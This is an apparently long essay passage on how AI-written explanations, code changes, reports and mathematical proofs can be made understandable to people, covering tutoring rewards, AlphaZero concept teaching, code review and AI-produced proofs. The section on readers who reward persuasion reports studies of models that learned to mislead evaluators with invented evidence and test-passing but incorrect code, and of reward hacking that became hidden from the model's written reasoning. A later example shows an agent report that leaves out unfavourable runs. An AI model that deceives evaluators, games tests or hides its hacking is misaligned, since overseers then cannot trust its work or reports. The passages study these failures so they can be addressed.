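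Much like K in the previous experiment, the penalty compensates for testing the student on the same problem the tutor explained. It also has a drawback, because a confused student sometimes needs to be shown a step. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that one of Google's tutoring models, which almost never gave anything away and raised success by only 4.3 points, withheld too much. Testing the student on a different problem would make the penalty much less necessary, since giving away the answer to one problem doesn't help with another. The tutor could then show a step whenever that helps the student learn.

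The researchers acknowledge that a delayed test of transfer would measure learning better, and that they haven't tested their tutors with real students. They also used only one student model. *PEARL* (2026) describes a more elaborate simulated student for training tutors. It separates the student's thinking from its decisions about what to do, to make its learning more realistic and easier to control.

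Realism is hard to achieve because a language model differs from a human student. It has already read many textbooks, so it can fill in a standard trick that an explanation skips, where a real beginner would be lost. It doesn't get bored partway through or forget what it read a few days later. It may also respond to a phrase that happened to precede correct answers in its training data but means nothing special to a person. A developer can instruct the model to act like a confused 14-year-old, but then the reward depends on how well the model plays that role.

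### From a student network to four grandmasters

One project moved on from teaching a proxy learner to teaching people. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) wanted to find out what AlphaZero had learned that the best players hadn't, and whether those players could learn it from AlphaZero.

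The researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's network. For each position, the network produces thousands of numbers, and they treated a concept as a direction in which those numbers can shift. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero rated best with worse sequences it had evaluated, and looked for a simple direction that separates them at every move.

This produced many candidate concepts, but most were useless for teaching, some because they applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tried teaching each one to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than 20% of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions to match the finished program's preferences, then tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A further filter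 kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games.

Unlike the rewards for the teacher and the tutor, this test used new positions. It also had a comparison group, which studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved too, but significantly less than students that studied positions chosen for the concept.

The researchers then took four grandmasters through the same three steps. Each player first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. Next, the players studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried to solve new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

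In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black would want to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then moved it back to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn move has left a weakness in front of the king. The grandmaster called this "clever" after seeing it. The same player found none of AlphaZero's four plans for that concept before studying and two afterwards.

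All four players improved. Their percentages correspond to increases from 0 to 5 puzzles out of 12 for the first player, 4 to 7 out of 12 for the second, 3 to 5 out of 12 for the third, and 6 to 7 out of 16 for the fourth. Together they went from 13 to 24 out of 52. The later journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that "machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level".

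That is probably right, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Some of the student networks had studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, but none of the grandmasters did. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it, so a player could improve simply by getting used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and each player had only 12 or 16 of them, so one or two lucky guesses could noticeably change a score. On one concept, about preferring space to extra pieces, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but failed to find its move in a new position afterwards.

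We also don't know how well the student network predicted what people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the filter. To check, the researchers would have had to show them some concepts that had failed and see whether they learned less from those. Schut and colleagues warn that teaching another AI system may be inherently different from teaching people.

The players saw AlphaZero's positions and moves, with no explanation in words, and worked out the reasons for themselves. People who have spent their lives studying chess positions can do this. Perhaps a number theorist could do something similar with a few well-chosen special cases of a new proof, but it would be a poor way to teach a beginner.

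### Readers who reward persuasion

Ratings are attractive because they are cheaper to collect than tests and come from real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) clearly showed their drawback in a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, one model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and a second model is then trained to give answers that the first predicts people will approve of.

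The researchers gave a model long passages, each with a question and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. They then asked 35 people to judge within three minutes which answer was correct. In one version of the experiment, the training used the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

After this training, people approved of the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. When the model was wrong, the share of people who believed it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Without being told to mislead anyone, the model had learned to pick out supporting evidence from the passage or invent it, and to make consistent arguments with subtle flaws.

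Something similar happened with programs. In a pilot, human evaluators mostly checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write incorrect programs that passed the tests people thought of. The programs also became harder to read, and evaluators' error rate rose from 31% to 46%.

The models were small by today's standards, and three minutes isn't enough to read a passage of several thousand words. With more time, people would presumably have caught more mistakes. But people often read AI-written work in a hurry. Later work, such as the 2026 experiment with graders of medical answers, suggests that a better judge helps a lot.

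Readers are especially weak judges of explanations. Wen's evaluators had to decide whether an answer was right, and they could look for evidence in the passage. A reader who rates an explanation has to judge their own understanding, so training on such ratings would strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth along with any real understanding the explanations produce.

Rewards can also distort a model's account of its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the grader had access to the model's written reasoning. This access made words about reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the grading, 61% rarer, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

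### Paying for human learning

Learner gain, too, can miss problems with an explanation. People can learn a good method from an explanation that conceals how the model got its result, or even from one that contains a mistake. For example, a reader of the proof about primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 could wrongly conclude that the number N is always prime, and still adapt the proof correctly to primes that leave remainder 5 when divided by 6. A developer would have to check explanations for correctness separately and reward only the gains from those that pass.

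The greater obstacle is the number of readers needed. The teacher model from Cetin and colleagues trained for 125 steps with 1,024 explanations per step, or 128,000 in all. Giving one reader per explanation a half-hour test would take 64,000 hours. One person's score is also very noisy. Suppose each reader answers one new question, and one explanation gets 40% of readers to the right answer while another gets 50%. By the usual statistical standards, we would need nearly 400 readers for each explanation to detect the difference reliably.

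Training can tolerate noisy rewards if there are enough of them, so it wouldn't need 400 readers every time. A developer could also adapt learning from human feedback by replacing approval with test scores. People would read a few thousand explanations and take tests on new problems, a model would learn to predict their gains, and the developer would train the explainer to increase the predicted gains. The predictor would have to keep learning, like the verifiers in prover–verifier games, because the explainer would soon find explanations that the predictor overrates. New readers would therefore have to read the explainer's latest explanations and take tests every so often. If predicted gains kept rising but measured gains didn't, it would be time to stop training.

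Much of the benefit may be possible without any training. Cetin and colleagues took 16 explanations of each problem from their teacher before its reinforcement learning and ranked them. Students that learned from the top-ranked ones made 90% as much progress as students that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For human readers, a model could write 16 explanations of a theorem, a proxy learner could narrow them down to four, and 400 students could try those four and a set of new problems. A trial of this size would detect a difference as large as the one between A and B in the tournament example, but probably not one of 10 points.

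400 readers is a small number for a topic that millions of students learn every year. But fewer than 400 people in the world may have the right background for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and each of them can read their first explanation of it only once.

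## How should AI-written code and reports be presented to the people responsible for them?

In software, somebody is responsible for every change to a program. A programmer, or increasingly an AI agent, proposes a change to the shared code by submitting a *pull request*. A colleague reviews it and then merges it, which makes it part of the program. Review is meant to catch mistakes, but it is also how reviewers keep up with what the program does.

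Agents now write changes faster than people can review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. They met it in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. By then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

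Review changed much more than the target figure suggests:

| Share of pull requests that... | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests tripled, partly because the company had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no reviewer commented on roughly quadrupled.

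A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have understood it. Some changes are trivial, and an AI reviewer may already have raised any issues. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than comparable ones by the same author. Because of this, He and colleagues think reviewers were engaging with them more, though the changes may have been waiting in a longer queue.

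*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. When people worked without AI, core members' pull requests got through faster and with less scrutiny.

### What an unchanged rate of reverts shows

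At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo a merged change) fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse. The researchers don't conclude more than that, because counting reverts misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that is slowly getting harder to maintain.

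We can learn even less from reverts about how well people understand the code. To revert a change, somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is safer than repairing it. Nobody reverts a change that works, even if nobody can explain it. People who don't understand a program will also find it harder to trace faults and riskier to undo anything, so a loss of understanding could lower the revert rate. We could learn more by picking some changes from last month and asking the people who approved them what each one was for.

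Figures on human involvement need the same caution. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), and Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model lists continued human involvement among its findings. But a person can steer an agent just by telling it that the page still loads slowly and to try again. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that counts of human interventions don't separate people who understand the code from people who only react to its output.

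Even this kind of involvement is shrinking. OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported by Udinmwen in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

### What readers of a program look for

In the 1980s Stan Letovsky wrote a doctoral thesis on what it means to understand a program. For part of it, he recalls in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026), he analysed what programmers said aloud as they maintained one. His paper *Cognitive Processes in Program Comprehension* (1987) describes them trying to work out the program's goals, the plans by which it achieves them, and which pieces of code carry out each plan. They kept asking why a piece of code was there, or how the program accomplished something it evidently did.

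Suppose an online shop asks a card company to charge a customer, and the reply gets lost. The shop can't tell whether the customer has paid, so it tries again, and the customer may pay twice. The usual remedy is a *key*, a random code that the shop creates once for each purchase and sends with every attempt. The card company charges only once per key.

The goal is to charge each customer once, and the plan is to send the same key with every attempt. How the code carries out this plan is harder to see, because one file creates the key, another saves it and a third sends it. Letovsky and Soloway called plans like this *delocalized* in a 1986 paper, and found that programmers who look at one part tend to guess wrongly about the rest. Someone who opens only the third file may mistake the line that reads the stored key for an old trick to save time, and replace it with one that creates a new key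 for each attempt. Customers would then be charged twice again.

All the tests may pass despite the mistake. A test that drops the first reply and then checks that the order ends up marked as paid will pass whether the customer was charged once or twice. A test that counts the charges would catch the mistake, but only someone who knows the goal would think to write it. Even then, a reader who sees that test pass doesn't know which lines prevent a second charge.

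Letovsky suggests in his essay that how easily people understand a program or a proof depends partly on its size relative to a library of ideas they already know. This is a good reason for an agent to use functions the program already has instead of writing its own. He allows for other criteria, and the shop needs at least one, because the shortest code that stores the key doesn't include the reason for storing it.

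### Would a maintainer merge it?

Coding benchmarks used to measure little besides whether tests pass. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) proposed the tougher standard of whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades an agent's work using hidden tests and criteria written by a maintainer, including whether the work follows the project's conventions.

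More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October. The task instructions leave out things a good colleague would infer, such as reusing existing code or writing tests that would catch a real bug. If the instructions mention a bug that also exists in a similar place nearby, the agent should fix it in both places. In the shop, that might mean noticing that the gift-card page also charges people twice.

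A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions earn a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This doesn't mean maintainers would merge 49.1% of its changes, because solutions can earn partial credit.

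The benchmark rewards some of what makes code understandable, because maintainers read familiar functions and conventions more easily than new ones. But a maintainer can be willing to merge a change and still be unable to explain it a week later, which Cognition doesn't set out to measure.

Code review was also imperfect before AI. In 80% of the benchmark's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and closer auditing often found subtle cases that the merged version had missed.

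### Repackaging one large change

Imagine that an agent fixes the shop's double charges and submits its work like this:

> Fix duplicate payments and tidy payment code. 38 files changed, 1,900 lines. All tests pass.

A busy reviewer will probably look through a few files, see nothing wrong and approve it. Here is another description of the same work:

> The goal is to charge the customer once for each purchase, even if the card company's reply gets lost. We plan to create one key when the customer presses Pay, save it with the order, and send it with every attempt. The card company remembers keys for 24 hours, so we stop retrying after one hour. We rejected never retrying because we would lose an order every time the connection drops. We also rejected asking the card company, before retrying, whether the customer has paid, because the first request may still be on its way and a "no" can be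 out of date a moment later. The instructions didn't cover a customer changing the basket after a failed attempt, so we made a judgement call to treat this as a new purchase and create a new key.

The agent also splits the change into four smaller ones:

| Part | What it does | Lines | How to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves the payment code into its own folder without altering what it does | 1,450 | Skim |
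| 2 | Adds a place for the key to each order | 60 | Read quickly |
| 3 | Creates the key and sends it with every attempt | 110 | Read every line |
| 4 | Adds tests, including one that loses a reply and counts the charges | 280 | Check what each test would catch |

The idea is in the 110 lines of part 3, less than 6% of the total. In the original version, the reviewer had to find those lines among files that had only been moved.

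Splitting changes is standard advice, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review* (2019), di Biase and colleagues had some developers review a change in one piece and others review it in parts. Those who reviewed it in parts raised fewer false alarms, but they didn't find more real defects or understand the reason for the change any better. Without the description, the table above would presumably have the same weakness.

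Reading order probably matters too. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan et al., 2022) found that developers are less likely to notice a bug in the last file they see than in the first. The shop has to merge part 1 before part 3, because part 3 builds on it, but the reviewer can read part 3 first, while fresh.

A statement of intent lets reviewers compare the agent's goal with what they wanted. This is useful because, in Cognition's experience, models struggle to infer what users intend. The statement serves the same purpose as the top level of a structured proof.

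The agent may have written the list of rejected alternatives afterwards without ever considering them. That matters for understanding how the agent works, but for a decision about the payment code, it matters more whether the objections are sound, which a reviewer can judge. A worse danger is that a fluent description persuades people to approve a bad change, just as explanations persuaded people to accept wrong answers in Bansal's experiments. Linking each sentence of the plan to the lines that implement it would help, so that "we stop retrying after one hour" links to the code that sets the limit.

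**The guided walk.** The reviewer can also follow one purchase through the code:

> At 14:00:00, Mia presses Pay for a £30 order. The checkout page creates the key 7f3 and saves it with the order. At 14:00:01, the payment code sends the request with 7f3. The card company charges Mia £30, but its reply gets lost. At 14:00:31, the payment code still has no reply, so it reads 7f3 from the order and sends the request again. At 14:00:32, the card company recognises 7f3 and repeats its first reply without charging Mia again.

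The walk takes the reader through all three files in the order the program uses them, which people tend to miss in a delocalized plan. The reader can also experiment with the example. If Mia adds a £5 mug to her basket at 14:00:10 and presses Pay again, the changed basket totals £35 and the shop creates a new key. The card company has never seen this key, so it charges her £35 on top of the £30 she has already paid.

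The change therefore doesn't fully achieve its goal, although all its tests pass. The reviewer could ask the agent to lock the basket until the shop knows what happened to the first payment.

**The judgement mark.** The note about the basket would lead a reviewer to try this case. Marks like this would restore something Tao values in human proofs, where readers can use signs of the author's struggles to see where to slow down.

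But an agent can mark only the assumptions it notices making, and reviewers may start to skip everything unmarked. A company could test whether its reviewers do this by planting errors in both marked and unmarked places and comparing how many they catch in each.

**The question before approval.** A tick-box asking "Have you understood this change?" would be useless, given how badly people judge their own understanding. A better question would be:

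> Suppose a colleague moves the line that creates the key, so that every attempt gets a new key. Which customers would notice, and would the old tests have failed?

(Customers whose first reply got lost would pay twice. A test that checks only whether the order ends up as paid would still pass.) To answer the question, people have to link a line of code to the goal. They can't do that by repeating the description, though they could paste the question into a chatbot.

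Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter version for companies that build the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or development and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student, and nobody could use AI during the meeting. Together, those people would have to know the design and the behaviour of the code thoroughly and be familiar with the results. They wouldn't have to explain why the AI model itself behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they had fixed the problem.

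The auditors would examine only a sample, which reduces the work. Sampling also helps because reviewers who were asked a question about every pull request would soon answer as automatically as they now approve. Students, too, seem to gain little from having to explain each line of a worked example, so it would be better to ask questions about changes like part 3 and not about those like part 1.

Nobody has yet shown that such audits work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully. This suggests that the prospect of an audit would make people check more, but they could check more and still not know what the code is for. In Bodkin and colleagues' own data from leading open-source AI projects, human reviewers write less per line of code as output grows, which is evidence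 of the problem but not that audits would fix it.

The support for statements of intent, guided walks and judgement marks is also indirect, because it comes mainly from students and from people reading proofs. Whether any of them helps a programmer understand an agent's change is still an open question. (There is more reason to think that programmers need the help, since those who let AI write everything did badly on Shen and Tamkin's quiz.)

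Companies could answer this question far more easily than mathematicians could. The company in He's study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month. It could have given half of them the usual description and half the longer one. A week later, it could have asked each reviewer something like the question about the key, to be answered without AI. With that many reviews, even a small difference between the two groups' answers would show up.

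### When agents do the research

In research there may be no single change to review, because the important information is spread across conversations, failed attempts and results that depend on one another. In *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, Cosme Llópez (2026) describes how quickly agents can produce such work. A student he supervised had formalized some mathematics in Lean for a bachelor's thesis. Agents later formalized everything in the thesis, along with part of one of his own papers, in only a couple of nights. He and the student haven't yet audited the results in detail.

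A proposal from November 2026 describes a shared workspace meant to help a research group work with AI agents over the long term. Every message, proof and document in it has an author, a history and a stable address. A label such as "Claude, for Ada" names both the agent that produced something and the person it was working for. People can try out ideas with their agents in private, and the group sees only what they choose to share. If two agents disagree, the disagreement stays on the record.

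Stable addresses would help provide the links that Letovsky's programmers were looking for. A lemma could link to the conversation in which the group chose its definition, or to the attempt that failed without it. Someone puzzled by the part of the original Riemann archive connected with Vandiver's conjecture could have followed such a link and perhaps learned that this part was only one possible approach.

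A complete record of agents talking to each other doesn't explain the work to people, since few will read a thousand pages of it, any more than they will read the code. When someone moves work from private to shared, it would be natural to ask them for a short note with the goal, the plan and the rejected alternatives. They should be able to write the note without help, because labeling work "for Ada" establishes only who is responsible for it, and Ada may have understood very little of it.

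Cosme Llópez acknowledges that people become the bottleneck if they have to approve every result, and that the group can't trust its results if they approve none. An early prototype, Stemma, implements part of the design, and the paper illustrates it with an invented example. A real group will have to work with Stemma for months to find out whether its members understand more of their agents' results.

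### Long reports

Agents also write up their work in reports that can run to hundreds of pages. One remedy is to link every claim to its evidence, so that readers can click from a sentence to the experiment, file or theorem behind it. This makes claims much easier to check, but even when a link is accurate, the evidence may not support the sentence.

Cosme Llópez mentions that OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, some with formal proofs, and that some of those proofs appear to establish weaker results than the papers claim. A reader who clicked through from a claim to its proof would find a theorem that the proof checker had accepted, and would have to compare the theorem with the claim to notice the gap.

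The same thing can happen with experiments. Suppose an agent tries out two ways of training a model overnight and reports:

> Recipe B is better than recipe A (73% against 71%; see runs 17 and 43).

Both runs exist, and both numbers are right. But the agent ran recipe A five more times that night, with scores from 69% to 74%, so a difference of two points could easily be luck. The report would be more useful if it said:

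> Recipe B may be better than recipe A. B scored 73% in its only run (run 43), while A scored between 69% and 74% in six runs (runs 12 to 17). Four more runs of B would show whether the difference is real. The recommendation in section 1 depends on the result.

The first version lets readers confirm the numbers. The second also gives them the reason for doubt, the runs that the agent had left out, and how much depends on the answer. (Whether four runs would be enough is itself a judgement call, and a careful reader might ask for ten.)

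The person responsible for a 200-page report may have only half an hour to read it. Most claims in a long report could be wrong without affecting what anyone does. An agent could put the few claims that would change the decision at the front, each with its evidence and its weakest point, and leave the rest for readers who want them. The agent might choose the wrong few, so the person responsible should also check some of the other claims at random.

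## Should a result be accepted before anyone can explain it?

The 700 or so AI-generated manuscripts that Cosme Llópez mentions all came out on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, from most areas of mathematics. By November the count had risen to 377 results, according to Torres. OpenAI had begun training the model that produced the papers on 28 August, according to its announcement *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

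*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions in special cases. That makes roughly 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted, which is a remarkably high rate for problems that experts had failed to solve.

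About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. But a Lean proof answers the original question only if its formal statement matches that question, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that these statements did. In mid-November Kevin Buzzard noted that people had still not run the standard checks on many of the proofs. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

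The best-known result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, is that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously been able to rule out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, said one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", referring to the most famous prize in mathematics (The Straits Times, *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'*, 2026). More than three dozen mathematicians gave The Verge their reactions, which Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) summarizes with words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". At the end of November, Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*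 (2026) still described OpenAI's results as mostly unintelligible to people.

### One disproof in May

An earlier OpenAI result had arrived in a more manageable way. It concerned how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

In a large square grid of n points with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair contains two points, so there are about 2n pairs at distance 1. Shrinking the grid until one unit is √65 grid steps gives more. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid now has 16 points at distance 1, which gives about 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give even more pairs.

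Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better than these grids. He proposed that for any power of n above the first, such as n to the power 1.01, the number of pairs is below that power once n is large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong by showing that, for some power above the first, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more pairs than that power.

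The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The company gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions. The news report *an openai model solved famous math* (2026) quotes two of them. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

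So people with the right background were commenting on the disproof from the start. That was feasible for one result, but doing the same for 722 papers would have taken a large part of the profession.

### What the two sides want

The argument over such results became heated in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The proof had 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean. Soon afterwards, Gamburd (2026) wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that, as far as was publicly known, no human had read it in full.

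Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They make the same point as Tao's August essay, that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and they object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They argue that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster "could destroy fertile ground". More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

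The letter criticizes the companies' goals and doesn't ask anyone to reject a correct proof. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, found this criticism naive. In his reply, published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he writes that nobody should have expected a corporation to share mathematicians' goals, and that mathematicians themselves have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produce.

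Doğan also asks why we should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while staying bad at explaining them. There is no reason in principle to assume this, but testing explanations on readers costs far more than checking proofs, so explanations will probably keep improving more slowly until somebody pays for those tests. Even with a perfect explanation, people need time to learn from it, so mathematicians still have to decide how to treat the result in the meantime.

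In the other response on the same page, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, says he would simply accept the result. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully take in. A formally verified proof adds to what mathematicians can use, and interpreting it may help them decide what is worth understanding. Nguyen compares this to finding a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now left to GPS without regret.

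Sailors can rely on GPS without understanding it because engineers understand it and can repair it. Likewise, no one person knows the whole classification, but different people understood different parts of it. A machine's proof is different if nobody can explain any of its hard part, because then nobody is in the engineers' position.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take nearly the opposite view from Nguyen. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they hold that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. Their best argument is that a proof is special because, in principle, we can go through it alone and needn't take anyone's word for the result. They acknowledge that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians do trust each other outside their own fields.

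Someone who hears that several kernels accepted the Riemann proof is relying on other people's word, just as they would be if they heard that ten specialists had read it. If insight were part of the definition of proof, readers who disagreed about whether an argument gives any would also disagree about whether the theorem has been proved. It is clearer to say that the Riemann hypothesis is proved and that people don't yet understand much of the proof.

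Gamburd distinguishes proofs that nobody has read but that are still readable from proofs too intricate for any person to fathom in a lifetime. He is more worried about the second kind, and he presumes that the 166 pages on fluid flow are the first. We can't tell which kind a new machine proof is until somebody has seriously tried to read it.

### Tao's rule

In his August essay, Tao proposes that a result should not be published unless its authors convincingly demonstrate that they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it that is correct and properly credits earlier work. The proposal doesn't change the definition of proof, but he would regard a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it.

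A talk is a good test because a person has to give it, whereas an AI system can polish a paper until nobody can tell how much its authors understood. Someone could memorize a talk that an AI wrote but would have trouble answering questions afterwards. If Doğan is right that AI will learn to explain, more authors will be able to pass the test, which doesn't count against the rule.

Tao offers the rule as a comment on the Leiden Declaration of June 2026. The declaration came out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Its 23 recommendations are milder than Tao's rule. They include disclosing the tools mathematicians use, providing formal proofs where feasible, and keeping credit and responsibility with people.

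OpenAI objected to part of this in August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how the proof came about. That seems fair. OpenAI also takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. But the declaration was presumably meant to cover more than correctness, and OpenAI leaves it to the mathematical community to place the results in context and bring the ideas "to life".

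### A counterexample

These positions are easier to compare on particular results. Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can never be the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers (all of positive whole numbers). In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides come to 61,917,364,224, so Euler was wrong.

This result is publishable under Tao's rule, since the expert talk takes about a minute, and Nguyen would accept it too. The case is harder for De Toffoli and Duede. Anyone can check the sum without help, which is what they value in a proof, but the sum gives hardly any insight into why these four numbers work. If a proof must give insight, this very convincing refutation would not count as one.

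Doğan's question hardly matters here because there is so little to explain. The interesting work is finding out afterwards what is true instead of Euler's conjecture.

Some counterexamples are more complicated. The unit distance disproof has to deal with arbitrarily large sets of points, so no single calculation settles it and readers need an argument. But counterexamples are becoming a smaller part of the problem. Gamburd reports that in August Gowers found AI's successes to be mostly counterexamples, but in October they made up only 78 of the 372 results.

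### A long case analysis

The four-colour theorem is the usual example of a result whose proof has too many cases for people to check. Appel and Haken's computer checked nearly two thousand configurations, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko soon asked whether a proof that no mathematician had surveyed in full was a proof. Haken seemed untroubled. He told a congress in 1978 that the computer could print the whole thing on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

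Appel and Haken would pass Tao's test. A machine checked the configurations, but they had devised the strategy themselves and could explain why checking those configurations was enough. Thomas Hales would also pass with his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. A proof assistant verified his proof in 2014.

De Toffoli and Duede would have to decide whether a reader who can follow the strategy but not the computation has checked the proof without help. If not, the four-colour theorem was unproved for decades and may still be. But if they count this as checking, they would have to accept a good deal of machine work.

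With an AI-written proof, the machine may have chosen the cases as well as checked them. A speaker could then report that the program eliminated all 2,000 cases without being able to explain why there are no others. That explanation is the most important part of the proof, and a speaker who can't give it should probably wait before publishing.

The mathematician Najib Idrissi takes a sensible middle position on such proofs in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026). If AI used a huge case-by-case argument to settle a question that had bothered him for years, he would be glad to know the answer, since truth has value even without insight. But he wouldn't consider the work done until somebody had found the structural reason. Nguyen could agree that knowing the answer has value. An AI system might well find the structural reason too, if Doğan's optimism is justified.

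### A theorem that others build on

Unexplained results matter most when other results depend on them. Four other papers in the October release cite the one on zeta zeros. Another paper settles whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either one when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. A mistake in either could invalidate the proof.

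Nguyen's case is strongest for the zeta result. Its formal statement is only nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function already in Lean's library. A mathematician who has checked those nine lines and trusts the kernel can use the theorem without knowing anything about its 199-page proof. Refusing to use it would delay other work without helping anyone understand it sooner.

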